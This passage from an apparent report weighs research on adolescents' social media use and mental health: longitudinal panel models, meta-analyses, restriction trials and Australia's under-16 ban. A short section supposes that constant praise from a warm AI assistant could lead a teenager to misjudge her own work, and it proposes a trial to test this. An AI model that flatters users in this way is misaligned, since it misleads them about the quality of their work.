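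A much smaller study, the preprint *Social media and smartphone use are associated with blunted striatal reward response*, found the opposite in one respect. Twenty-nine adolescents aged 13 to 15 played a gambling game in a scanner. Those who spent more time on social media gambled more, but their striatum responded less to unexpected wins and losses, and TikTok use accounted for most of this. With 29 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.37 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so significant results from studies this small tend to overstate the effect.

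The two results don't strictly contradict each other. Maza and colleagues measured the response while participants waited to see a face, and the preprint measured the response to winning or losing a bet. The habitual checkers in North Carolina also started out with a weaker response. Anyone who wants to base policy on such scans should worry that researchers can interpret either result as a sign of harm. They can explain a stronger response to reward in heavy users by saying that social media has sensitised them, or a weaker one by saying that it has dulled them and they now need more of it. Maza and colleagues treat both theories as plausible, whereas Shulman and colleagues consider the idea that adolescents seek thrills because they respond weakly to ordinary rewards to be largely discredited. Until researchers say in advance which pattern would count as harm, a scan can't distinguish a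 harmful effect from a harmless one.

To settle the direction of cause, researchers could scan a few hundred teenagers, randomly assign half to give up social media for some months, and scan them all again. This would show how the apps affect the brain's response to faces or money in a laboratory, but it would be limited evidence of what a 14-year-old will want at 20.

### Praise from an AI assistant

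These studies used money, faces and likes. None measured how teenagers respond to praise or attention from an AI assistant, and there are reasons to doubt that the results carry over.

Likes are scarce and unpredictable, and they come from people whose opinion matters to a teenager, whereas an assistant's praise can be constant. In the simple learning model, constant praise would soon stop having an effect because she would come to expect it. If she expects warmth of 8 out of 10 and gets 8 every time, the part in brackets is zero whatever her learning rate. Her mood would change only when the assistant became critical, or when a new version of the model was colder than the old one. On this reasoning, a social media feed resembles a slot machine more than a flattering assistant does. The greater danger is still that the praise leads her to misjudge her own work, which could happen just as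 easily to an adult.

Adolescents differed from adults most clearly when peers were watching, and an AI companion that acts like a 16-year-old friend might have some of the same effect as a peer, even on a girl who knows it is software. It might also have none, since its approval can't raise her standing at school.

The meme experiment would be easy to adapt. Researchers could give teenagers and adults the same writing task and randomly assign each person a warm or neutral assistant. Both assistants would give equally accurate comments on the work. Researchers could compare changes in mood, how long people kept talking to the assistant, and how well they judged their own writing afterwards. AI companies already have the users and software to run this test, though they would need consent from the teenagers and their parents.

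## What longitudinal studies show about social media and young people's mental health

In the meme experiment, the adolescents' mood fell within 15 minutes, but it may have recovered later that day. To look for lasting harm, researchers ask the same young people about their social media use and mental health every year or so and see how the answers change. These longitudinal studies are the main evidence on whether social media use harms many teenagers, a few or hardly any. Supporters of family choice, redesign and delay disagree about this, among other things.

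A one-day survey may show that girls who spend four hours a day on Instagram are sadder on average than girls who spend one, but it can't show why. Instagram may make them sad, sad girls may turn to Instagram, or trouble at home may cause both. Researchers who follow the same girls over time can check whether the sadness or the heavy use came first. They can also compare each girl's mood in years when she used Instagram more with her mood in years when she used it less, so that her temperament or her family's income can't easily explain the difference.

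Even this comparison cannot rule out some other explanations. Suppose a girl's friends drop her. She starts spending more evenings on her phone, and a year later she is depressed. Her phone use rose before she became depressed, but losing her friends may have caused both.

### How a model separates one person's changes from differences between people

A within-person effect is what follows when someone's use rises above her own average. The usual tool for estimating it is the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. It first splits every answer into two parts:

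use this year = her usual use + this year's difference

symptoms this year = her usual symptoms + this year's difference

The "random intercept" is her usual level, which the model estimates from all her answers while allowing for changes across the whole group. The "cross-lagged" part then links one year to the next:

next year's symptom difference = a × this year's symptom difference + b × this year's use difference + everything else

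Here *a* measures how long a bad spell lasts, and *b* is the within-person effect of use. A matching equation tests whether symptoms predict later use.

Take two invented girls, Ella and Noor, whose symptoms are at their usual level this year.

| | Usual use | Use this year | Usual symptom score | Score next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ella | 4 hours | 5 hours (+1) | 6.0 | 6.2 (+0.2) |
| Noor | 1 hour | 0.5 hours (−0.5) | 2.0 | 1.9 (−0.1) |

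Ella usually spends three hours a day more than Noor and scores 4 points higher, which is 1.33 points per hour. But when either girl's use moves an hour from her own usual level, her score the next year moves by only 0.2 points, so b = 0.2. The rest of the gap comes from lasting differences between them. If Ella's symptoms were 1 point above her usual level this year, and a were 0.2, her predicted score next year would be 6.2 even if she kept to her usual four hours.

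The method can also hide harm. If spending four hours a day on social media keeps Ella sadder every year from 12 to 16, the model treats her sadness as part of her usual level, not as an effect of use. The method also misses any harm that everyone in the study shares. If social media makes friendships worse for a whole year group, including the girls who stay off it, comparing those girls with one another won't show it. This gap is serious because part of the case for age limits is that families are caught in a collective trap.

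### Two large studies with different answers

In *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence*, Nagata, Otmar and colleagues (2025) fitted this model to data on 11,876 American children. The children joined a national study at age 9 or 10 and answered questions once a year for three more years. They reported their time on social media, while a parent or other caregiver completed a checklist of the child's depressive symptoms. Average use rose from 7 minutes a day to 73.

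Social media use didn't reliably predict symptoms between the first two surveys. In the second and third intervals, children whose use was above their own usual level had slightly more symptoms a year later, with coefficients of 0.07 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.12) and 0.09 (0.04 to 0.14), respectively. Symptoms didn't predict later use in any year.

These coefficients are in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their average. For the last interval, the standard deviation was 1.54 hours for daily use and 2.52 points for symptom scores. A child who used social media about an hour and a half more than usual would therefore score about 0.23 points higher a year later (0.09 × 2.52). This is a rough upper estimate because both standard deviations include differences between children, and a single child's answers vary less than the whole group's. It is also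 rough because Nagata and colleagues transformed the hours before fitting the model.

Caregivers rate each symptom 0, 1 or 2, and the average score in the last year was 1.69. The coefficient of 0.23 is an average rise, so it could mean that 23 children in 100 each go up by one point, which their parents might not notice. It could also mean that 5 in 100 go up by nearly five points while the others don't change, and some of those five might need a doctor.

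Nagata and colleagues adjusted for family conflict, income and harmful childhood experiences, but couldn't rule out other causes that changed from year to year. Some of the later surveys took place during the pandemic, when a child whose family had a particularly hard time might have gone online more and become more depressed.

Cheng, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of model in *How do social media use, gaming frequency, and internalizing symptoms* and found no such effect. Their data came from #BeeWell, a survey of 25,629 pupils in Greater Manchester with yearly waves from 2021 to 2023. The pupils were 12 and a half on average at the start. They reported their hours on social media on a normal weekday and rated themselves on ten statements such as "I worry a lot".

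Pupils who generally used social media more had more symptoms of anxiety and depression, with a correlation of 0.27 among girls and 0.12 among boys. Pupils also tended to have more symptoms than usual in years when they used it more than usual. But higher use in one year didn't predict more symptoms the next. The coefficients were −0.006 for girls, and −0.034 and −0.001 for boys in the two intervals, all too close to zero to count as effects. Symptoms didn't predict later use either.

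A small sample can't explain the result. For girls, the confidence interval extends only to 0.006 points per extra hour, on a scale with a standard deviation of about 0.43. The interval therefore excludes effects larger than about 1.4% of a standard deviation per hour, whereas the effect in the American data is roughly 6%.

Cheng and colleagues point out that the year between surveys may be too long. A cruel comment can upset a girl for a weekend and be forgotten by the next survey. The link within the same year is consistent with a short-lived effect, but it would also appear if unhappy pupils scrolled more or if a bad year at school caused both. Cheng and colleagues cite a study that tracked adolescents daily and found no significant effect of time on social media on suicidal thoughts. But these thoughts were more likely on days when adolescents had more bad experiences online than usual,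 and less likely on days when they had more good ones than usual.

### Whether early adolescence is the riskiest time

A government choosing an age limit needs to know how many fewer teenagers would be depressed if they all used social media less, and a within-person coefficient is little help with that. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared heavier users with lighter ones, using yearly surveys of 1,195 young people in Melbourne, whose schools had joined the study when the students were about 9.

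The researchers built a statistical model that predicts a person's chance of high depressive symptoms from her social media use the year before and other factors, including her earlier symptoms, sleep, support from parents and experience of bullying. They then used the model to predict everyone's outcome twice, first as if they all used social media for more than two hours a day, then as if they all used it for less than one. The difference between the two predictions estimates how many cases the extra use adds, provided the model includes everything that affects both use and symptoms.

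The study gives risk ratios and extra cases, which together imply the approximate rates below.

| Group | High depressive symptoms after under 1 hour a day | After over 2 hours a day | Extra cases per 100 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls aged 12–13 | About 15 in 100 | About 26 in 100 | 10.8 (2.7 to 18.9) |
| Boys aged 12–13 | About 6 in 100 | About 13 in 100 | 7.2 (0.7 to 13.7) |
| Everyone aged 12–18 | About 22 in 100 | About 28 in 100 | 6.3 (2.7 to 9.9) |

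At older ages, the effects were about half the size of those at 12 and 13. This is some of the best support for delaying access, but the intervals for the youngest are wide, so it is very uncertain how much age matters. Few 12-year-olds in the sample used social media for more than two hours a day, and those who did may have been unusual in ways the researchers didn't measure. They also reported their use in 2015 and 2016, before TikTok launched internationally. Vijayakumar and colleagues couldn't separate children who used social media a little from those who didn't use it at all, so the results bear more directly on a time limit than on a ban.

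London researchers Shen, Girela-Serrano and colleagues (2026) also compared heavier and lighter users in a cohort study, *Social networking site use, depressive and anxiety symptoms in adolescents*. Children who already used these sites for over three hours a day when they started secondary school more often had depressive and anxious symptoms two years later, according to Birkbeck's *Heavy social media use in early adolescence associated with later depression*. The study can't rule out that low mood led to the heavier use, since an 11-year-old whose mood is only beginning to fall may already be scrolling more when the study starts. Imperial College London's *Children’s extended social media use linked to increased depression and anxiety* therefore claims too much when it says the study can rule this out.

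*Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (Orben, Przybylski and colleagues, 2022) examined how the link between social media use and life satisfaction varies with age. In British surveys of 84,011 people aged 10 to 80, the link between heavier use and lower satisfaction was strongest in younger adolescents. Among 17,409 people aged 10 to 21 who were followed over time, those who used social media more than they usually did were slightly less satisfied with their lives a year later, but only at certain ages, including 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys. These ages roughly match the timing of puberty in each sex.

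Taken literally, this would mean a lower age limit for girls than for boys, which *Conceptualizing age‐appropriate social media to support children's digital futures* calls hard to turn into policy. In the Melbourne results, however, the estimated risk was highest at 12 and 13 in both sexes. The two studies measured different outcomes, life satisfaction and depression, and Vijayakumar and colleagues think their different method may also explain the discrepancy.

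In the weeks before Australia's social media ban, Bilston, Brown and colleagues at the University of New South Wales surveyed 365 Australians aged 10 to 15 for *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (2026). Those who had used social media started at age 11 on average. Starting one standard deviation later was associated with scoring 1.23 points lower on a 21-point anxiety scale and 0.93 points lower on a 24-point depression scale.

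These differences look large next to Nagata's 0.23 points, but they come from a single survey. Parents who let an 8-year-old use Instagram probably differ from other parents in many ways, such as how closely they supervise their children. Bilston and colleagues did not adjust for such differences when they tested each link. The survey is the first of four waves in a study whose plan the team published as *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026), so the later waves can test whether symptoms change over time.

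### Combining the studies

*Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development* (Teague, Somoray and colleagues, 2026), the most extensive recent meta-analysis, pools the results of 153 longitudinal studies of children and adolescents. Across the 24 studies of social media use and later depression, the correlation was 0.09. If use and symptoms both follow a bell curve, a teenager in the heavier-using half would have about a 53% chance of being in the half with more symptoms, compared with 50% if there were no link.

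The correlations were stronger for substance use (0.14) and later problematic internet use (0.21). The correlation with anxiety was 0.05, too uncertain to rule out zero. The link with depression remained when Teague and colleagues included only the studies they rated as good.

Only about a fifth of the pooled results adjusted for how the children were doing at the start. Without that adjustment, a girl who is depressed at 13, scrolls a lot and is still depressed at 14 counts as evidence that use predicts depression. The results also varied far more between studies than chance would explain. The correlation between social media use and depression was about 0.12 in studies that followed children for up to a year, but only 0.03 or 0.04 in longer ones. That may be because the effect fades, or because children's initial symptoms predict their symptoms a month later better than their symptoms four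 years later.

In *Does time on social media make teens anxious and depressed?* (New England Times Engage, 2026), Australian researchers John Gleeson and Sue Cotton describe their smaller meta-analysis of 37 studies, covering nearly 80,000 people aged 10 to 24. Time on social media accounted for less than 1% of the differences in anxiety and depression, and the link was no stronger in recent studies, even though platforms had added endless feeds and more notifications. Gleeson and Cotton doubt that restricting access will reduce these symptoms much.

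Teague and colleagues report a stronger link with depression in early adolescence, whereas Gleeson and Cotton found no stronger effect in younger adolescents. These findings can both be right because they compare different age groups. Teague and colleagues found the difference between 12- to 15-year-olds and children aged 6 to 11, while Gleeson and Cotton compared younger adolescents with older ones. The second comparison is the relevant one for an age limit of 16, which rests on the assumption that use does more harm at 13 than at 17. The Melbourne study supports that assumption, but Gleeson and Cotton's pooled results don't.

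### Why the results differ

The studies measure different things and call them all social media use. Puukko, Hietajärvi and colleagues (2020), in *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms*, followed 2,891 Finnish adolescents and found that depressive symptoms predicted slightly higher active use later, while active use didn't predict symptoms. They asked how often the adolescents chatted, shared pictures and followed their friends' updates, so a boy who watches strangers' videos for four hours a night without posting or messaging would have a low score.

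| Study | Ages | Measure of use | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagata and colleagues | 9–13 | Hours a day | Each child with her own usual level | Slightly more symptoms a year later, after the first interval |
| Cheng and colleagues | 12–14 | Hours on a weekday | Each pupil with her own usual level | No effect a year later |
| Puukko and colleagues | 13–19 | Chatting, sharing, following friends | Each adolescent with her own usual level | Symptoms predicted use, not the reverse |
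| Vijayakumar and colleagues | 12–19 | Hours on a school day, in three bands | Heavier users with lighter ones | About 6 more cases of high depressive symptoms per 100 |
| Orben and colleagues | 10–21 | Estimated use | Each person with her own usual level | Slightly lower life satisfaction at certain ages |

An extra hour may also mean something different at different ages. The American children averaged only 13 minutes a day in the second survey, so a rise above their usual level probably meant getting a first phone or account for many of them. Most of the Manchester pupils already used social media regularly, so their answers show what happens when existing use rises or falls. Starting social media at 11 could therefore have an effect even if an extra hour at 13 does not.

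All these studies rely on people's own estimates of their use, and the phone logs described earlier show how poor such estimates can be. Random errors usually make a link look weaker than it is, especially in within-person models. These models subtract each person's usual level, which leaves only small changes, and much of those may be due to faulty memory. If unhappy teenagers overestimate their hours, however, the link looks stronger than it is. In the American study, caregivers rated the symptoms, so a child's low mood couldn't distort both answers, but a caregiver who sees a child on the phone all evening might be quicker to call her withdrawn.

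Even an accurate measure of time on social media would not show what a teenager does there. Cheng and colleagues got much the same results when they separated posting and chatting from browsing. Steinsbekk, Nesi and Wichstrøm (2023), in *Social media behaviors and symptoms of anxiety and depression*, distinguish posting about oneself from liking and commenting on other people's posts. Neither distinction captures the content a teenager sees, such as chess lessons or dieting videos, which is what a recommender controls.

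The largest differences may be between individuals. *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use* (2026) found that stronger reactions to comparing oneself with people who seemed better off predicted a rise in depressive symptoms among early adolescents, while the amount of social media use did not. One girl may be unaffected by a classmate's holiday photos, while another feels worse about her own life after seeing them. A study that averages across both girls will show a small effect even if the effect on the second is large, and a sample with more girls like her will show a larger one.

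### Two readings of a small effect

Haidt's group and its critics mostly accept that the measured effects are small, but disagree about whether social media causes them and whether they are large enough to matter. Candice Odgers, a developmental psychologist who criticised Haidt's book in *Nature*, argued that the link over time runs the other way, and that "young people who already have mental-health problems use such platforms more often" or differently. *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*, a review on Haidt's own site, After Babel, replies to her.

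Haidt's side has a good case on the direction of the link between social media use and symptoms. Neither Nagata nor Cheng found that symptoms predict later hours of use, and Puukko's result concerns only active use. Another study Odgers relied on followed 597 Canadian pupils and found that depression predicted later use in girls. After Babel points out that the estimate for boys of how well use predicted later depression was slightly larger and narrowly missed statistical significance.

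But After Babel overstates its evidence. It concludes that three high-quality studies found that social media use predicts later depression and related problems, yet by its own description, one of them tested only whether earlier psychological problems predict use. That study also used the same American children as Nagata's. The other two are Nagata's study and an earlier one of 6,595 American adolescents. In the earlier study, adolescents who used social media for more than three hours a day had a 60% higher risk of anxiety, depression or similar problems than those who didn't use it. Cheng's result, from a larger sample than either, conflicts with both findings.

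The two sides also judge the size of the effect by different standards. After Babel calls Nagata's effect "medium-sized", following a guideline that ranks coefficients against those in other studies of this type and treats 0.03 as small, 0.07 as medium and 0.12 as large. Cheng and colleagues use the guideline too, but they also apply a minimum of 0.10 that the psychologist Christopher Ferguson and a colleague proposed. They argue that a result below this minimum probably means little, because in large studies even unrelated things tend to correlate at about that level. Nagata's 0.09 is therefore above medium by the guideline but falls just short of the minimum. Because psychologists often find small effects, a medium rating under the guideline doesn't show that an effect matters to a child.

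In *There Is No Evidence That Time Spent on Social Media Is Correlated*, a meta-analysis of 46 studies, Ferguson, Kaye and colleagues had already concluded that there was no evidence of a link between hours of use and teenagers' mental health. When Teague's results came out, Ferguson said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and meta-analysis* that screen time might predict "barely 1% or less" of mental health outcomes, and that even this was probably too high. Ferguson was right that most of the studies didn't adjust for earlier problems. Ferguson also mentioned publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, but Teague's tests detected it for substance use and for aggression among gamers, not for depression.

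A difference between groups can involve many people even when it explains little of the variation in depression. If 22 in 100 teenagers are highly depressed in one group and 28 in 100 in another of equal size, much like the lighter and heavier users in Melbourne, the correlation between group and depression is about 0.07. Group membership then explains 0.07² = 0.5% of the variation. A sceptic could cite the 0.5% and a campaigner the six extra depressed teenagers in every hundred, and both would be describing the same data correctly. Teague and colleagues add that the effects they found are about as large as those of physical inactivity or a poor diet, which governments take seriously.

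If social media causes those six extra cases, that is a strong reason to act. But the smaller a link is, the more easily something else could produce it. For example, if conflict at home had a correlation of 0.3 with both social media use and later depression, it alone would create a correlation of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 between them. Teague and colleagues found the same correlation, and few of the studies they pooled measured enough about families to rule out this explanation.

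In the same set of reactions, Amy Orben said these studies show associations and can't prove that social media causes harm, but that they strengthen the case for protecting children online. Associations may be enough to justify turning off notifications at night, but a ban needs firmer evidence. Trials in which people cut down their social media use are better suited to providing it.

### What the studies don't measure

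Nearly all this research is about symptoms. *Everyday Digital Technology Use and Youth Health*, a review of 267 longitudinal studies, found that the most commonly studied outcome was mental health, mainly anxiety and depression. Young people's developing interests and abilities, such as the ability to write an argument or to decide when to stop scrolling, can suffer without any symptoms. For example, a boy who gives up the violin at 13 because his feed is more fun may still be cheerful at 14.

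For skills, Teague and colleagues found three studies that linked social media use with school results (correlation −0.07), but the link disappeared when they excluded the studies they rated as poor. Three more studies measured how young people see themselves, which is the closest the review gets to identity. Heavier users had a somewhat worse view of themselves (correlation −0.14). None of these measures would show whether a young person's goals come largely from their feed, which can happen even when they think well of themselves.

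Evidence on possible benefits is also limited. In *Massive analysis of longitudinal data links social media to poorer mental health* (Dolan, 2026), Samantha Teague says families often describe digital media as a source of creativity and stronger friendships. Her team found no link between digital media use and better peer relationships. It couldn't test effects on creativity, empathy or imagination because researchers hadn't studied them rigorously over time. There were also too few studies of AI chatbots to pool.

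A study of how preferences form would need different questions. Researchers could ask 12-year-olds what they enjoy, what they hope to do and how much they care about their looks, and record what their feeds show them. They could repeat the questions every year until the participants turn 18, and ask whether they are glad about how they have changed. Differences in what the feeds showed might help explain why one girl took up chess and another lost interest in it. Only the platforms have complete records of what each user saw, so the study would need their cooperation or a law requiring it.

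## What happened when young people's use was restricted

Unlike yearly surveys, an experiment can rule out most other causes of low mood, such as conflict at home, if researchers decide at random who cuts down their use. Random assignment spreads unhappy homes roughly evenly between the groups. Of the most prominent experiments of 2026, the British government's pilot involved teenagers but didn't assign them at random, and a set of four randomised experiments tested young adults rather than teenagers.

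### The British pilot

In May 2026, families with a child aged 13 to 17 tried restricting social media at home for a month. *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned from the research firm Savanta, draws on interviews with 309 teenagers and their parents before the trial and 307 afterwards. Parents used the phone's built-in controls to restrict Snapchat, TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, X and Reddit. A comparison group of 78 families changed nothing.

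| Restriction | Kept to it fully | Kept to it with changes | Did not keep to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes a day per app | 32 of 75 (43%) | 28 | 15 |
| No access from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m. | 53 of 81 (65%) | 23 | 5 |
| Apps removed | 51 of 73 (70%) | 19 | 3 |

The UK government's *Children and parents to pilot social media bans, time limits and curfews* describes the original plan, which was to run for six weeks and cap use at one hour a day. A limit of fifteen minutes a day on each of six apps would allow 90 minutes in total, but a girl whose friends are all on Snapchat would get only fifteen minutes with them.

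Teenagers in all three restricted groups described better sleep, mood and concentration. Reports of better sleep were most consistent with the curfew, which families were also most willing to continue. However, many teenagers just scrolled more before 9 p.m. and again in the morning. Removing the apps helped most with concentration, but it also reduced contact with friends more than the other restrictions did. Parents often assumed that WhatsApp, which the trial did not restrict, would fill the gap. One 14-year-old, who didn't have many phone numbers, pointed out that WhatsApp requires them. Britain's planned ban also relies on messaging to keep friends in touch.

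Savanta gives no figure for how much longer anyone slept, because this was an interview study and nobody monitored the phones. The comparison group is also weak, because families joined the group they felt most comfortable with and some switched later. Those who chose the curfew often had a bedtime phone rule already, and many of them noticed little change. The month also included a school holiday with good weather. Savanta says the study can't establish cause and effect. The government still said the results supported its under-16 ban, according to MLex's *Teens less stressed, focus more in school when off social media* (2026). Ministers had announced the ban on 15 June, before the interviews were finished.

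The pilot is more useful as evidence about which limits teenagers keep to. One 13-year-old had already set a time limit before the study but soon got used to pressing "ignore". Parents who could grant extra minutes admitted giving in under pressure. Families preferred a rule that they could adjust in advance for age or occasion and that then stayed fixed, which fits the evidence that teenagers reason better when they are calm than late at night. Participants kept to the 15-minute cap least, but it had one advantage for teenagers learning to choose for themselves, because some participants began to ration their minutes and put messages ahead of scrolling.

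Teenagers in all the restricted groups tended to be irritable at first and calmer after about a week. A one-week trial might therefore have found that restriction makes teenagers miserable. Even this month-long trial was too short to show whether the calm lasts.

### When few people keep to the limit

Andrea Howard, a developmental psychologist at Carleton University in Canada, and her students ran the four randomised experiments. They wanted to repeat a 2018 study in which American undergraduates limited Facebook, Snapchat and Instagram to 10 minutes each per day. The undergraduates became less lonely, and those who started with high levels of depression became less depressed, but most other measures showed no difference.

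The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn't Improve Well-Being* describes a series of experiments. For the first three, researchers recruited 644 iPhone users under 30. Some used social media as usual for three weeks, while others were limited, generally to 30 minutes a day. All sent in screenshots of their phone's usage log and answered weekly questions about depression, anxiety, loneliness and life satisfaction. The researchers also tried variations, such as limiting only the apps that participants thought affected them most. No version meaningfully improved well-being.

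But hardly anyone kept to the limit. Participants had been averaging nearly three hours a day, and of the 346 people with a time limit who provided later data, only 10% stayed under 30 minutes a day for even one week. In the fourth experiment, with 229 people, the researchers raised the limit to an hour and sent daily reminders. More than half of those with the limit didn't meet it on any of the 21 days, and two people met it every day. Use in the group with the limit fell slightly, but not enough to distinguish it from the group without one, and well-being didn't differ either.

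Experiments like these compare everyone who received a limit with everyone who didn't, whatever they went on to do. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat comparison. If a limit does nothing for people who ignore it, then

average difference between the groups = share who comply × effect on those who comply

Suppose that cutting down to half an hour a day improves a person's mood by 0.3 standard deviations, a respectable effect. If everyone complied, an experiment with about 175 people in each group would have a good chance of detecting it. If only 10% complied, the average difference between the groups would be 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 standard deviations, and the experiment would need more than 17,000 people in each group for the same chance.

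The null result is therefore good evidence that asking 22-year-olds to cut down achieves very little when they have no particular wish to change, but it is poor evidence about what would happen if they did cut down. The few participants who used less reported no greater improvement than people who carried on as usual. However, that comparison is no longer randomized, and people who can keep to a limit probably differ in other ways from those who can't.

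Limits may work better for people with more to gain. *Limiting social media to one hour a day reduces loneliness* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which a one-hour daily cap reduced loneliness among young adults with symptoms of depression and anxiety. Howard also thinks that people who are distressed by social media or motivated to change may benefit from a plan of their own. That would favour targeted help over a universal cap. However, none of these experiments included younger teenagers, and a parent can enforce a limit on a 13-year-old in ways a researcher can't with an adult.

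### One teenager or a whole class

In the pilot and in Howard's experiments, participants cut down their use while their friends carried on. Such experiments can make a ban look worse than it would be, because a ban would restrict their friends too. Savanta warns of this, since some of the loneliness that teenagers described came from being restricted when their friends were not.

*Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) argues that trials on individuals can miss any harm that social media does to teenagers who stay off it. It also argues that most trials measure the effect of quitting after years of use, whereas parents and governments want to know what happens when a child joins. Both points are fair, but they make the theory that social media harms teenagers harder to test, because its supporters can explain away any trial in which quitting didn't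 help. Those supporters need to describe a trial that could count against the theory.

The obvious way to test a restriction is a cluster-randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign whole classes or schools. Such a trial needs many pupils because classmates resemble one another, so each extra pupil from the same class adds less information than an unrelated pupil would. If 5% of the variation in mood lies between classes, 3,000 pupils in classes of 30 provide only about as much information as 1,200 pupils assigned individually.

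Born in Bradford, a British health research programme, is leading the IRL Trial, which restricts social media for entire school classes. Savanta expects it to give much stronger evidence on mental health than the pilot. The trial's results were not yet available in July 2026.

### Australia's law after three months

Australia's law restricts accounts for everyone under 16 at once, so it should in principle show what happens when a whole peer group leaves. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares the answers 803 children aged 10 to 15 gave just before the law took effect in December 2025 with their answers in March and April 2026. *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, explains that the university's Social Media Lab helped design the evaluation, so the "Stanford report" in some news coverage is the same study.

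| Measure | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Child has an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Child used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Child uses messaging at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Child thinks most children of the same age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Child thinks those without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
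| Parent unaware of the child's use, among children who used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

About 13% of the children had an account before the law but not afterwards. Most of them, 10% of the whole sample, kept using the platforms without an account of their own. The other 3% had not used any restricted platform in the previous four weeks.

Losing an account can still matter. Education Next's *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?* points out that a 14-year-old who watches YouTube logged out can't comment and that YouTube can't personalise her feed through an account, though YouTube's sister company Google might do something similar through her browser. If the worry is that a recommender learns a girl's forming tastes and feeds them back to her, a logged-out feed based on less data about her is some improvement, even if she watches just as much.

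Haidt and two colleagues see faster progress, citing the platforms' removal of 4.7 million accounts belonging to an estimated 2.5 million children. Those figures and eSafety's can both be right, because a child who loses Snapchat but keeps TikTok still counts as an account holder in eSafety's survey, and some children opened a new account after losing the old one. Education Next's commentators, who hope the law succeeds, object that counting accounts is too weak a test of success and that total screen time ought to fall. The survey can't be used to tell whether it did, because eSafety didn't ask about hours until the follow-up, but children reported using social media about as often as before.

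Evasion explains only some of this. Among the children who still had an account, 50% said a platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age, 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or over, and 18% said the platform's check had got their age wrong. Only 11% had help from a parent, and 7% had used a VPN, which hides a user's location. Children could give more than one reason. The results so far mostly show the effects of a law that companies had barely applied.

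Other surveys found that many accounts remained accessible. According to TechSpot's *Australia social media ban kids mostly isn't working*, the Molly Rose Foundation found that 61% of 12- to 15-year-olds who had held accounts could still get into at least one.

### Well-being and side effects

Sleep quality, self-esteem, distress and general well-being didn't change in eSafety's survey, but low compliance could hide an effect here too. If losing every account improved a child's well-being by 0.3 standard deviations, and 13% of children lost every account, the average would rise by only about 0.04, which a survey of 803 children would probably miss. The stable averages also offer little reassurance to critics who feared isolation, because so few children were cut off.

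Before the law, 44% of children expected it to have a bad effect on them and 19% expected a good one. Three months in, 65% said it had made no difference, 20% reported a bad effect and 12% a good one. By contrast, *Australia Social Media Ban* (2026), a Family Online Safety Institute press release about a survey by the pollster Ipsos, reports that a majority of parents and children saw benefits for children's mental health. People can believe that a law has helped even when standard questions about distress show no change. The eSafety result deserves more weight here because it compares each child's answers before and after the law.

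The ban also reduced access to news, mainly for the children whose use it succeeded in restricting. *Australia has already banned social media for under-16s* (Given, 2026) describes a survey in which 51% of these young people reported a significant drop in their access to news. Few 14-year-olds who lose TikTok will read a newspaper instead, and following public affairs is a clear example of an interest that is still developing at that age.

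The fall in parents' awareness is also worrying. Some children may now hide their use, and some parents may assume the law has dealt with it. A girl who gets a threatening message may be slower to tell her mother if she isn't supposed to have the account. But awareness fell only among parents of girls and parents of 10- to 12-year-olds, and it may have been unusually high in the weeks before the law, when the subject was widely covered in the news.

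eSafety found no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots, assistants or companions. This is only weak evidence that teenagers won't replace Instagram with an AI companion, because most of them still had Instagram.

All these comparisons are between different times of year. Families answered the first survey near the end of the Australian school year and the second during term, which probably explains why children reported more homework and might explain some of the extra messaging. Without a group of similar children not covered by the law, eSafety can't separate the law's effects from those of the time of year or months of publicity.

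### Comparing teenagers on either side of 16

In *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, a study from the University of Newcastle in Australia, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) surveyed 436 adolescents before the law took effect and 408 of them about three months after. They used a regression discontinuity design, comparing those just under 16 with those just over. A boy of 15 years and 11 months should be much like a boy of 16 years and one month, except that the law covers only the younger one. If the law works, daily use should jump at the sixteenth birthday.

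The estimated jump in daily use at age 16 was about 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other, so the estimate is compatible with almost any effect. It was based on 87 people, 49 below the cutoff and 38 above it, because the method excludes anyone whose age is too far from 16. The estimate for time spent per day was based on 135 people. Barnes and colleagues say that the study was underpowered. Its results do not show that the ban had no effect.

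The comparison has problems that more participants wouldn't fix. Australian teenagers can also get a learner's driving licence at 16, which may change how they use their phones. Some of the 16-year-olds were 15 when the law began, so it applied to them for a while too. Teenagers just under and just over 16 may also be in the same class, so comparing them would miss any change in how their whole year group socialises. The design is therefore poorly suited to measuring the collective benefit that supporters of age limits care about most.

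The simpler figures are more informative. In the week before the follow-up, more than 85% of under-16s still used a restricted platform. But the share of 14- and 15-year-olds who used social media every day fell from 78% to 69%, while among those aged 16 and over it rose from 80% to 89%. If the younger group would otherwise have followed the older one, the law cut daily use by 18 percentage points. On a separate question about daily use of the restricted platforms, the share fell from 77% to 65% in the younger group and from 89% to 85% in the older one, a smaller difference of 8 points. Barnes and colleagues present these figures only as descriptive, and the sample came largely from one state and partly through social media advertisements. Still, a modest reduction in daily use among 14- and 15-year-olds looks more likely than none.

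Few of these adolescents increased their use of AI companions either. Depending on the age group, 8% to 12% said they had spent more time with them since the law, and 23% to 40% said they had spent less.

### Whether enough teenagers will leave together

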